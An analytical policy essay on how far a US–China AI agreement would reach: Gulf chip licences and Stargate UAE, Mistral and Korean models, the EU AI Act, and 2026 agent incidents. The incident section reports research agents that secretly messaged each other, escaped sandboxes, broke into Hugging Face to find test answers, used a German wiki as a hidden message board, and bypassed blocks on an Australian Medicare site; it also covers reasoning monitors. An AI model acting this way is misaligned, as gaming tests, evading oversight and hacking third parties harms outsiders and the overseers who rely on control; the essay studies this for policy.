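The US government brought the UAE and Saudi Arabia under its chip controls in 2023 (Lennart Heim, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, ChinaTalk). On 19 November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promises continuous monitoring, but doesn't list the requirements. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* urged the department to publish them. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the licences bar particular customers or specify who may operate the chips.

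G42's 35,000 GB300s come to about 88,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what the first two buildings should hold. The rest would need further approvals or licences held by American companies. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. A full gigawatt would take about 500,000 GB300s, so the project depends on years of further American approvals. This gives Washington strong control over how the campus grows, though licences give it much less control over chips that have already arrived.

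While OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster, they can stop a training run, close accounts or delete model weights from the machines, probably without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi. Washington can give orders to both companies, so it can restrict how the chips are used even after they are installed. It would lose this control over any part of the cluster that G42 ran by itself. The UAE will also want some of the capacity for its own use. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If they use those models through OpenAI's service, OpenAI can still cut them off.

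The UAE has jurisdiction over the buildings, the staff and the company that owns the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the Emirati government ordered G42 to break a licence condition, the company would be unlikely to resist, because the order might well come from Tahnoun himself. The government could also restrict the campus's electricity. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of current national demand.

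If the UAE physically seized the chips, it would have a large amount of compute. By the earlier estimate, the main training run for DeepSeek's V4 Pro would take about 8 million chip-hours, which 253,000 H100-equivalents could supply in about 32 hours. A real run would take longer, because no developer could use the whole site that efficiently. The UAE would also have to run the machines without American support, and the seizure would presumably end its supply of new chips and its partnership with OpenAI. These consequences make seizure very unlikely while relations are good, but they would deter the UAE less if Washington had already used its licensing power to cut off the supply of chips.

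One concern is resale, since Chinese developers have already used American chips in Southeast Asia, as the engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia planned to do. In ChinaTalk, Jimmy Goodrich also worries that the Malaysian company YTL hosts a large Nvidia cluster across the street from a data centre operated by the Chinese company GDS. GDS is a possible customer, though its proximity doesn't show that it has access to the chips.

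Renting also leaves less evidence than smuggling, because no hardware crosses a border. A Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary in another country, or through a reseller who buys capacity in bulk. The cloud company would know its direct customer but not who was training a model. Washington and the UAE have promised to work together on know-your-customer checks, and the November 2026 rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers also covers data centres abroad. The checks will need help from Gulf companies that are themselves looking for customers. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible Emirati export. The Saudi firm DataVolt has a similar aim for its data centre at NEOM, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026).

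Resale is the only one of the five levers where Beijing has much power, because Chinese law applies to a Chinese customer wherever it rents. Beijing could, for example, require its developers to report large training runs abroad and share the reports with Washington. That would help with a problem that neither the US nor the UAE can easily solve alone. But it would also help enforce rules that hold back Chinese companies, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

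### Models trained in the Gulf

The Gulf's own models are well behind the frontier, and a shortage of compute doesn't seem to be the whole reason. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek needed for V3 fifteen months later. V3 was close to the best models of its time, but Falcon 180B was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Unlike V3, Falcon used all its parameters on every token, and it was trained on about a quarter as much text, so much of the difference came from design and data. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, such as the 2025 Falcon-H1 series, the largest of which has 34 billion parameters.

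Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released K2 Think with G42 in September 2025. K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think V2, which followed in January 2026, uses a 70-billion-parameter base model that the university trained itself. Humain has ALLaM, a model for Arabic. All of these models are much smaller than Kimi K3, and they are probably more than a year behind the best American models.

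K2 Think also shows a limit of the American terms. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But an Emirati developer can download a Chinese model without any ties to the company that made it. If the UAE did take control of its chips, it would probably start from a published model such as K3.1 Pro, which would save much of the work of training one from scratch.

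### What the war with Iran changed

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

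By September, Emirati officials were redesigning the campus, according to The Straits Times. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. They were considering drone and missile interceptors, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final decision.

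It is hard to say how much the war delayed construction. The first phase missed its third-quarter date, but the original target, set in May 2025, was the end of 2026, and the Ajman data centre has run more than a year late. Investment has continued. Khazna is preparing the next phase in Abu Dhabi, and in September MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that building had started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. In April, Epoch AI expected that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow new data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute. Gulf investment includes Emirati money for OpenAI's data centres in the United States, so a financial shock in the Gulf could also slow construction of those American data centres.

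The five levers leave out a power seen in the war, the ability to destroy other countries' data centres. Iran has this ability despite having no frontier models and few AI chips, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind it. The 0.9 starting share for conflict in the coverage sum assumed that nearly all the danger lay between the United States and China, so it should be slightly lower. The change should be small because damage to a data centre falls far short of a catastrophe.

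### Inside the American half, for now

Gulf compute is currently on the American side of any deal with Beijing. Washington controls the supply of chips, American companies are to run the main cluster, and the host governments have much to lose by breaking the terms. China cannot offer a substitute soon, because the full Stargate UAE cluster would need more than twice the compute Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

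The Emirati compute would fall outside the reach of US–China talks if G42 or the military began running a large part of it without an American operator. The same could happen less visibly if sales grew to customers whose identity nobody checks properly. Washington could also weaken its position by approving several years of chips at once, or by cutting the UAE off completely. After 2030, a large supply of good Chinese chips would give the Gulf states an alternative.

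The direct effect on coverage would be small. Two million H100-equivalents in early 2028 would be about 1% of the world's compute if the total keeps growing at its recent rate, or 3% if it only doubles each year. If the share of loss-of-control risk outside the two governments' reach rose by that much, the ceiling of 0.76 would fall by about 0.01. It could fall further if the UAE used the chips to become a serious developer, although Falcon's record suggests that chips alone would not be enough.

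In talks on a compute cap, Chinese negotiators would want the Gulf's American chips to count towards the American total, because otherwise the United States could get around the cap by building abroad. Satellite images make large data centres in open desert fairly easy to find, but they would be much less useful for finding sites underground or inside mountains. Washington could report how many chips it had licensed, but inspectors would need the UAE's permission to check where the chips were and who was using them.

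## Mistral and South Korea's national models: developers outside the two countries

The Gulf states are buying huge numbers of chips but have not built strong models, while France and South Korea have better developers but far fewer chips. Premise 1 is that American and Chinese firms build nearly all frontier models. It would begin to fail if French or Korean companies reached the frontier, and a US–China agreement would not bind those companies' governments. None has reached it yet, but the closest are Mistral, in Paris, and several Korean companies that have been competing for state support.

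### Mistral Large 4

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. On 29 October 2026 the company published the weights of Large 4, its flagship model, after a three-week preview. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives its size as about 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, the same number as in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

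If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the cluster equals about 9,500 H100s. Two months of training at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3 would then amount to roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than V4 Pro's main run needed, but about a quarter of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released fourteen months earlier.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on the version in use in early October. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, notes that open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did better. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the preview also cost more than four times as much per task as open models of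 similar ability.

Mistral then gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning. By Mistral's own figures, this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%, level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The fast rise may mean that Mistral had left easy gains untouched, or that the extra training focused on this kind of task. Mistral claims the lead among open-weight models in coding and defensive security, but it made the claim before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67% on Terminal-Bench in Artificial Analysis's tests.

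Funding has become less scarce. Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round and ASML led the previous one, so two of the chip industry's key suppliers now own part of Mistral. Nvidia and several American funds also invested.

### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 the South Korean government started a contest to build a national model. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams entered. The science ministry cut the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, added a start-up called Motif, and cut Motif in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain.

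Motif had the best benchmark results of the four teams in the August round. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry said that 47 was tenth in the world and the highest score from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users awarded the rest (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done less well on usability. Giving weight to usability makes sense if the aim is a model that Korean companies will use, but it also means that the state is lending its chips to the three teams with the lower scores for general ability.

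Each of those teams can use about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026. Renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to an official estimate reported in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Ryu now says that support on this scale is not enough to keep up with frontier models.

The ministry therefore plans a separate frontier project. Nam (2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*) puts the public investment at 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. That is about $290,000 per chip, which would rent a B200 for nearly five years at the current teams' rate, so the budget probably includes several years of running costs. Participating companies must add private money. One member of parliament put the total at 16 trillion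 won, according to 서 (2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*).

The project is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry expects to choose two finalists from the existing contest, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The government has not decided who will run it or whether to set up a new company. The project aims lower than the original 95% target. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu says competing on equal terms with the richest American companies is unrealistic, but thinks Korea could come close to China's best models.

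### The gap on one index

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out on 27 October 2026. It is a better measure than earlier versions because tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of it.

| Model | Developer | Earlier version | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | 58 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, United States | – | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | – | 46 |
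| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | – | 32 |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral, France | 38 | 25 |
| Motif 3 | Motif, South Korea | 47 | – |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 | – |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 | – |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | 31 | – |

Large 4's score of 25 comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, so it deserves some caution. The summary also reports that twelve models with open or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points under the new version, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Public tests had probably inflated the open models' scores, although the new version also includes harder scientific work.

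Mistral's later training does not narrow the gap much. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so a gain of 13 points on that test adds only 1.3 points to the total. Even if Large 4 had improved by 13 points on every test in the index, it would score 38, still 20 points behind Opus 5.5.

The Korean models' current scores are harder to estimate. If Motif 3 also lost 12 to 16 points, it would now score 31 to 35, about level with GLM-5.3, though that may be too high. In October, Downing described Large 4, which scored 38, as the best model from outside the United States and China. That cannot be right if Motif 3 still had 47 on the same scale. A revision of the index between August and October could explain the conflict, in which case Motif 3 might rank below Large 4. Either way, the best French and Korean models are more than 20 points behind the leader. The contest's original target, 95%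 of the top score, would now be 55, which even Google's best model did not reach.

Index points do not convert neatly into months. On Mistral's own figures, Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 at coding two months after Z.ai published that model's weights. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, so Large 4 might be eight or nine months behind in hacking. It is probably further behind in general ability, since it trails GLM-5.3 by 7 points on the index. A lag of a year or somewhat more seems a fair guess, which fits the earlier estimate that a wealthy third state could get within a year or two of the frontier.

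### What catching up would take

Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, xAI, which owns its own, is the easier American developer to compare.

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| xAI, all chips, end of 2025 | about 660,000 |
| Korean frontier project, planned | perhaps 50,000 |
| Mistral, cluster for Large 4 | about 9,500 |
| Each remaining Korean team, late 2026 | about 2,500 |

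The figure for the Korean project assumes that a Vera Rubin chip does five times the work of an H100 and twice the work of a Grace Blackwell. The comparison may slightly understate Mistral's compute, since it leaves out any chips the company has outside this cluster. But xAI had about 70 times as much compute almost a year earlier, and a few extra clusters would not close that gap.

Mistral's cluster would need nearly nine months to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The planned Korean cluster could do it in about seven weeks, though GPT-5 will be well over a year old when the project starts. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that Mistral trained its previous flagship on about 3,000 H200s, equal to about as many H100s. Its training cluster therefore tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. The world's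 stock of AI compute has been growing almost as fast, so Mistral is gaining on the rest of the industry only slowly.

Mistral, however, presumably trails the best Chinese developers because of its data, its methods and the amount of reinforcement learning it does. Compute doesn't explain the gap, because by the estimates above Large 4's main run used more compute than V4 Pro's, yet Large 4 is no better than DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash. A developer in a third country could improve its data, methods and reinforcement learning without a giant data centre, as DeepSeek did, so South Korea's goal of approaching the best Chinese models looks attainable. Reaching the American frontier would also take tens of times more chips and enough customers to pay for them.

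Building the next French or Korean cluster would also take Washington's permission, because both countries rely on Nvidia chips. American officials could refuse the licences, but that would cause a serious quarrel with an ally. They have less power over chips already installed there than over those in Abu Dhabi, because Mistral runs its own machines and no American operator could switch them off.

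### Which government could bind Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind, the much stronger developer that builds the Gemini models, also has its headquarters outside the two countries, in London. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own American research team in 2023.

British ministers can already block some foreign purchases of British AI companies and assets on national security grounds, and Parliament could make it a crime for Google's London staff to train a certain kind of model. But Google could then give the project to its staff in California, who have access to the same code and chips, so the ban would delay the model and Britain would lose the jobs.

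Google DeepMind would find an American ban harder to escape. Washington has authority over the parent company, its bank accounts, its American data centres and its decisions about release, and the London staff could not carry on without Google's machines. Google DeepMind therefore counts as American for premise 4, which concerns each government's control over the actors under it, and does little to reduce what a US–China agreement could cover. Britain could offer a place to stay to unhappy researchers who left the company, but they would have to find their own chips.

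### How Brussels reaches American and Chinese developers

The European Union has no frontier developer, but frontier developers want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

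Every provider must respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and provide information to the companies that build on their models, and those from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers that publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these additional requirements.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. They must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Providers that publish the weights are not exempt from these duties.

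The European threshold is a tenth of the usual 10²⁶. V4 Pro's main training run is almost exactly at the European threshold and Large 4's is above it, but a US–China agreement that used the higher threshold would cover neither model.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, but those that do not sign it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and the first list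 of signatories included no Chinese developer.

The EU's rules are stricter for American companies than anything Washington requires, since President Trump's scheme for reviewing models before release is voluntary. If the United States and China promised each other that their companies would test frontier models for extreme risks, the EU could already legally enforce much of that promise on models sold in Europe. South Korea's AI law also applies to foreign companies, but its largest fine is only 30 million won, or about $22,000.

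The EU's AI Act covers only the European market, so a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe and selling it everywhere else. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it does little about a system that escapes its developer's control during training. It also excludes military uses, so it doesn't address most of the risk of conflict. It is weak against published weights because nobody can recall them, and a start-up in Beijing with no property in Europe might not pay the fine. The Act therefore works best on large American companies with many European customers.

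### Are they too far behind to matter?

Mistral and the Korean teams are unlikely to be the first to build a system nobody can control, because they trail the frontier by about a year and new dangerous abilities have so far appeared first in American models. In the coverage sum, actors outside the two governments' reach account for 5% of the risk from loss of control. Nothing about these developers suggests that the figure should be higher today.

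Misuse does not require the most capable model. Suppose the US and China had barred their companies in the summer of 2026 from publishing any model as good at coding as GLM-5.3. Mistral would still have released Large 4 in October, and on its figures, that would have made the same level of ability publicly available only two months late. The preview also did well in hacking tests, tying with GLM-5.3-Flash on a separate cyber index. The previous estimate, that such a rule could delay wide access by one to two years, therefore looks too optimistic for coding and hacking. A rule at the level of K3.1 Pro would delay access for longer, since Mistral is far behind that model, and for longer still if French and Korean developers depend on Chinese publications for their own progress.

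Restrictions also create demand for developers they don't cover. In June, Washington withdrew Fable and Mythos for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in regulated industries now ask above all for business continuity, because they fear losing access to a closed model. Stock has a commercial interest in saying this, but the worry is reasonable. If the two powers jointly limited what their companies may offer, more of those customers would turn to Mistral, and the French government would have a strong commercial reason to reject terms it did not help write.

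Researchers could move as well. Mensch and the other founders of Mistral came from American-owned companies, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, based his new company, AMI Labs, in Paris. They cannot take their old employers' chips with them, so their moves matter little while the frontier keeps advancing, but they would matter in a long pause. Mistral would still be far behind if American and Chinese developers stopped for three months, but in two years a company with its staff and a cluster like the one South Korea plans could probably catch up to where they had stopped and publish its model's weights.

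## The agent incidents of 2026: American models, harm in other countries

In the coverage sum, actors under the American and Chinese governments accounted for 95% of the risk from loss of control. Some evidence on this came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models running inside the companies had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Hugging Face, July

The larger incident began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and without the safeguards on the versions that customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the damage came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Copies of this model,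 working as agents on separate tasks, found a way to leave each other messages and reached the internet through flaws in OpenAI's systems. They guessed that Hugging Face, the American site where Moonshot later published Kimi K3, might hold the answers to the test.

From 10 July the agents used exposed login details and unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they took a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first disclosure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected it to the intrusion the next day, notified Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

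The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and they failed. Most of them already had the right answer but kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that.

The Hugging Face incident is a mild case of loss of control. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, and the agents were back on the internet the day the system was ready. But the team didn't yet understand the problem, and it began shutting down the tests once it did.

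### The Medicare portal, June to September

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that on 18 June an OpenAI research team had assigned an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried one Australian health agency without success, then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote to the server. The data were aggregated statistics and included no individual's records. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

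The delay was worse than the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
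| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Australian government was therefore responsible for only about a tenth of the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and now thinks it is better to warn people even with partial information. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

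OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, but other countries were affected too. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents also used a German site as a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks.

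Anthropic made a similar disclosure in July. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, notes that internal models at both companies had hacked third parties, and that both companies paused training on new models before largely resuming it. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

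### Did control fail where the argument expects?

In all three disclosures, frontier American companies were running their own models internally. The model that behaved worst had never been used by a customer, so no rule about releases or published weights would have applied to it. These incidents fit the strongest part of the argument from dominance, that loss of control begins with whoever builds and runs the most capable systems. OpenAI's review of its past activity covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Few organisations outside the United States and China could run agents on that scale, let alone with reduced safeguards.

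These are only the incidents that somebody looked for and published. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching for others. A developer that doesn't search will have nothing to report, wherever it is based, so the lack of a similar Chinese disclosure is very weak evidence that Chinese developers have had no such incidents.

Three cases are also too few to support a figure like 95%. Even if they were independent, finding all three in the US or China would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 63% of such incidents starting elsewhere (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). They are not independent, since two came from one company in the same summer. All three are also American, so they support only half of a claim about two countries, and taken alone they support regulating OpenAI more than they support talks with Beijing.

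It is also unclear how much the Medicare breach depended on a frontier model. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities seen in the Hugging Face attack, and open models have trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months. Anyone who runs such a model as an agent with poor supervision could have a similar accident in any country.

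Outside testers have already had accidents. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which a configuration mistake left OpenAI's models connected to the internet. The target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model attacked that site. OpenAI also reported an attack during testing by UK AISI. Washington could make OpenAI set conditions for its testers, but it has no direct authority over a British agency.

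A starting share of 0.95 for loss of control still seems reasonable for the most dangerous systems, which are the ones that matter for catastrophe. That share will probably fall as strong agents spread. If it fell to 0.8, the ceiling on coverage would drop from 0.76 to 0.70.

### A warning line that leaves out the victim

The coverage sum counts risks by where they start, not by where the harm occurs. This makes little difference in the Hugging Face case, because the source and the main victim were both American companies. But the Medicare breach started in the United States and affected Australia. A channel between Washington and Beijing would include the US government, which has authority over the source of that breach, but not the Australian government, which had to deal with it.

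The Center for American Progress uses the July incidents to argue for an "AI red phone" on which the US and Chinese governments would share urgent safety concerns in real time. Such a line would not have helped Australia in June, because OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach until its retrospective review, which followed the Hugging Face incident.

Suppose instead that OpenAI had told Washington in mid-August, as soon as it had a record of the breach. American officials would have had little reason to tell Beijing about an Australian statistics website. The site still had the flaw, which Services Australia confirmed only on 15 September, so a detailed warning would have shown Chinese officials a way into an Australian government server. Even with a vague warning, Canberra would have had to rely on Beijing to pass it on.

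A direct line between rivals is more useful for keeping one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack, but a third country could make the same mistake. A reporter asked Albanese whether a state actor was behind the Medicare breach. If Australia had found the intruder by itself in June, it might well have suspected China. An American message to Beijing would not have corrected that, because Australia needed to hear from the US government or OpenAI.

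The simplest route was for OpenAI to contact the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency. ASD's cyber security centre learned of the breach from Services Australia on 15 September. If OpenAI had contacted the centre directly in mid-August, it would have known a month earlier, and a report addressed to a national cyber agency would have been harder to overlook than an email among tips from the public.

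Washington could also have passed the warning on. The United States and Australia were already working together on the risks of AI agents through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In July, ASD (2026) was directing Australian organisations to joint Five Eyes guidance on those risks. But Washington can pass on a warning only if an American agency knows about the incident, and the federal review scheme for frontier models is voluntary and mainly concerns access before release.

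Australia is considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. It would probably work on companies that want to do business in Australia, much as the EU's rules do in Europe. Such a duty could have removed most of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the incident and said nothing. To shorten the 54 days before OpenAI knew, it would also have had to require the company to look for incidents.

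OpenAI has its own scheme for publishing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it released with six reports on 16 September, a week before Albanese made the Medicare breach public. But public reports are a poor substitute for a direct warning, because a victim needs time to repair the flaw before everyone else learns of it.

The two governments could deal with much of this between themselves. They could agree that every American and Chinese developer must promptly notify the owner of any system, in any country, that its agents break into. Australia would benefit without taking part in the talks, but it would have no way to insist on such a clause or to complain if a company ignored it.

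A small extension of the coverage sum gives an idea of what the clause might be worth. Let p be the share of harm that the two governments prevent at the source, w the share of the remaining harm that a prompt warning would avert, and v the share of harm that falls on people who get the warning. The total reduction is then

p + (1 − p) × w × v

The values used here, 0.5 for p and 0.4 for w, are again only illustrative. If warnings reach only the United States and China, and harm is proportional to population, v is about 0.2 and the reduction is 0.54. If warnings reach everyone, the reduction is 0.70. Loss of control contributes 0.38 to the ceiling, so this difference changes total coverage by about 0.06. That estimate is probably a little high, because the two countries have more than a fifth of the world's computers.

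### Stopping the agent at its source

The best reply to all this is that if p in the formula is close to 1, it hardly matters who gets the warnings, because there is little left to warn about. With p at 0.9, the gap between warning two countries and warning everyone shrinks from 0.16 to about 0.03. For example, a rule that kept OpenAI's agents inside the company's own systems would protect Canberra and California equally, no matter who negotiated it.

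The reply is fairly convincing in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. These figures may overstate the safeguards' effectiveness, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident. Still, requiring a company to use safeguards it already has is among the easiest forms of AI regulation.

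An alert only helps if somebody acts on it. In late May, six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been quick enough to interrupt the Hugging Face intrusion, which developed over days. The Medicare agent seems to have finished in about an hour, so even a prompt response might have come too late.

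The reply therefore holds only while the developer is watching, understands what it sees and can stop the run before an agent reaches someone else's system. It also requires that no one else is running an equally capable model without those precautions. That condition will become less likely to hold as open models improve.

How much China's cooperation matters depends on how much the US would lose by taking a precaution alone. The US government could order American companies to monitor their internal tests without any other country's agreement, and would lose little by it. Slowing AI development is harder to do alone. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a general pause "because the Chinese won't pause". An agreement with China could make the more demanding precautions politically possible,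 and other countries would also benefit.

They would still need to hear about their own weak points. If OpenAI had stopped its agent on 18 June, the flaw in the Medicare site would have remained, and nobody would have emailed Services Australia about it.

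## The US–China AI dialogue of September 2026: what it covers

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the American and Chinese governments opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The dialogue is the closest they have come to the bilateral channel that the argument from dominance depends on. It is also the best evidence on the last factor in the coverage sum, the share of the risk within their reach that the two governments would prevent.

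### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The previous US–China dialogue on AI met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. The American experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted to discuss export controls.

AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, promised a protocol of best practices for keeping "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models. Bessent thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead in AI.

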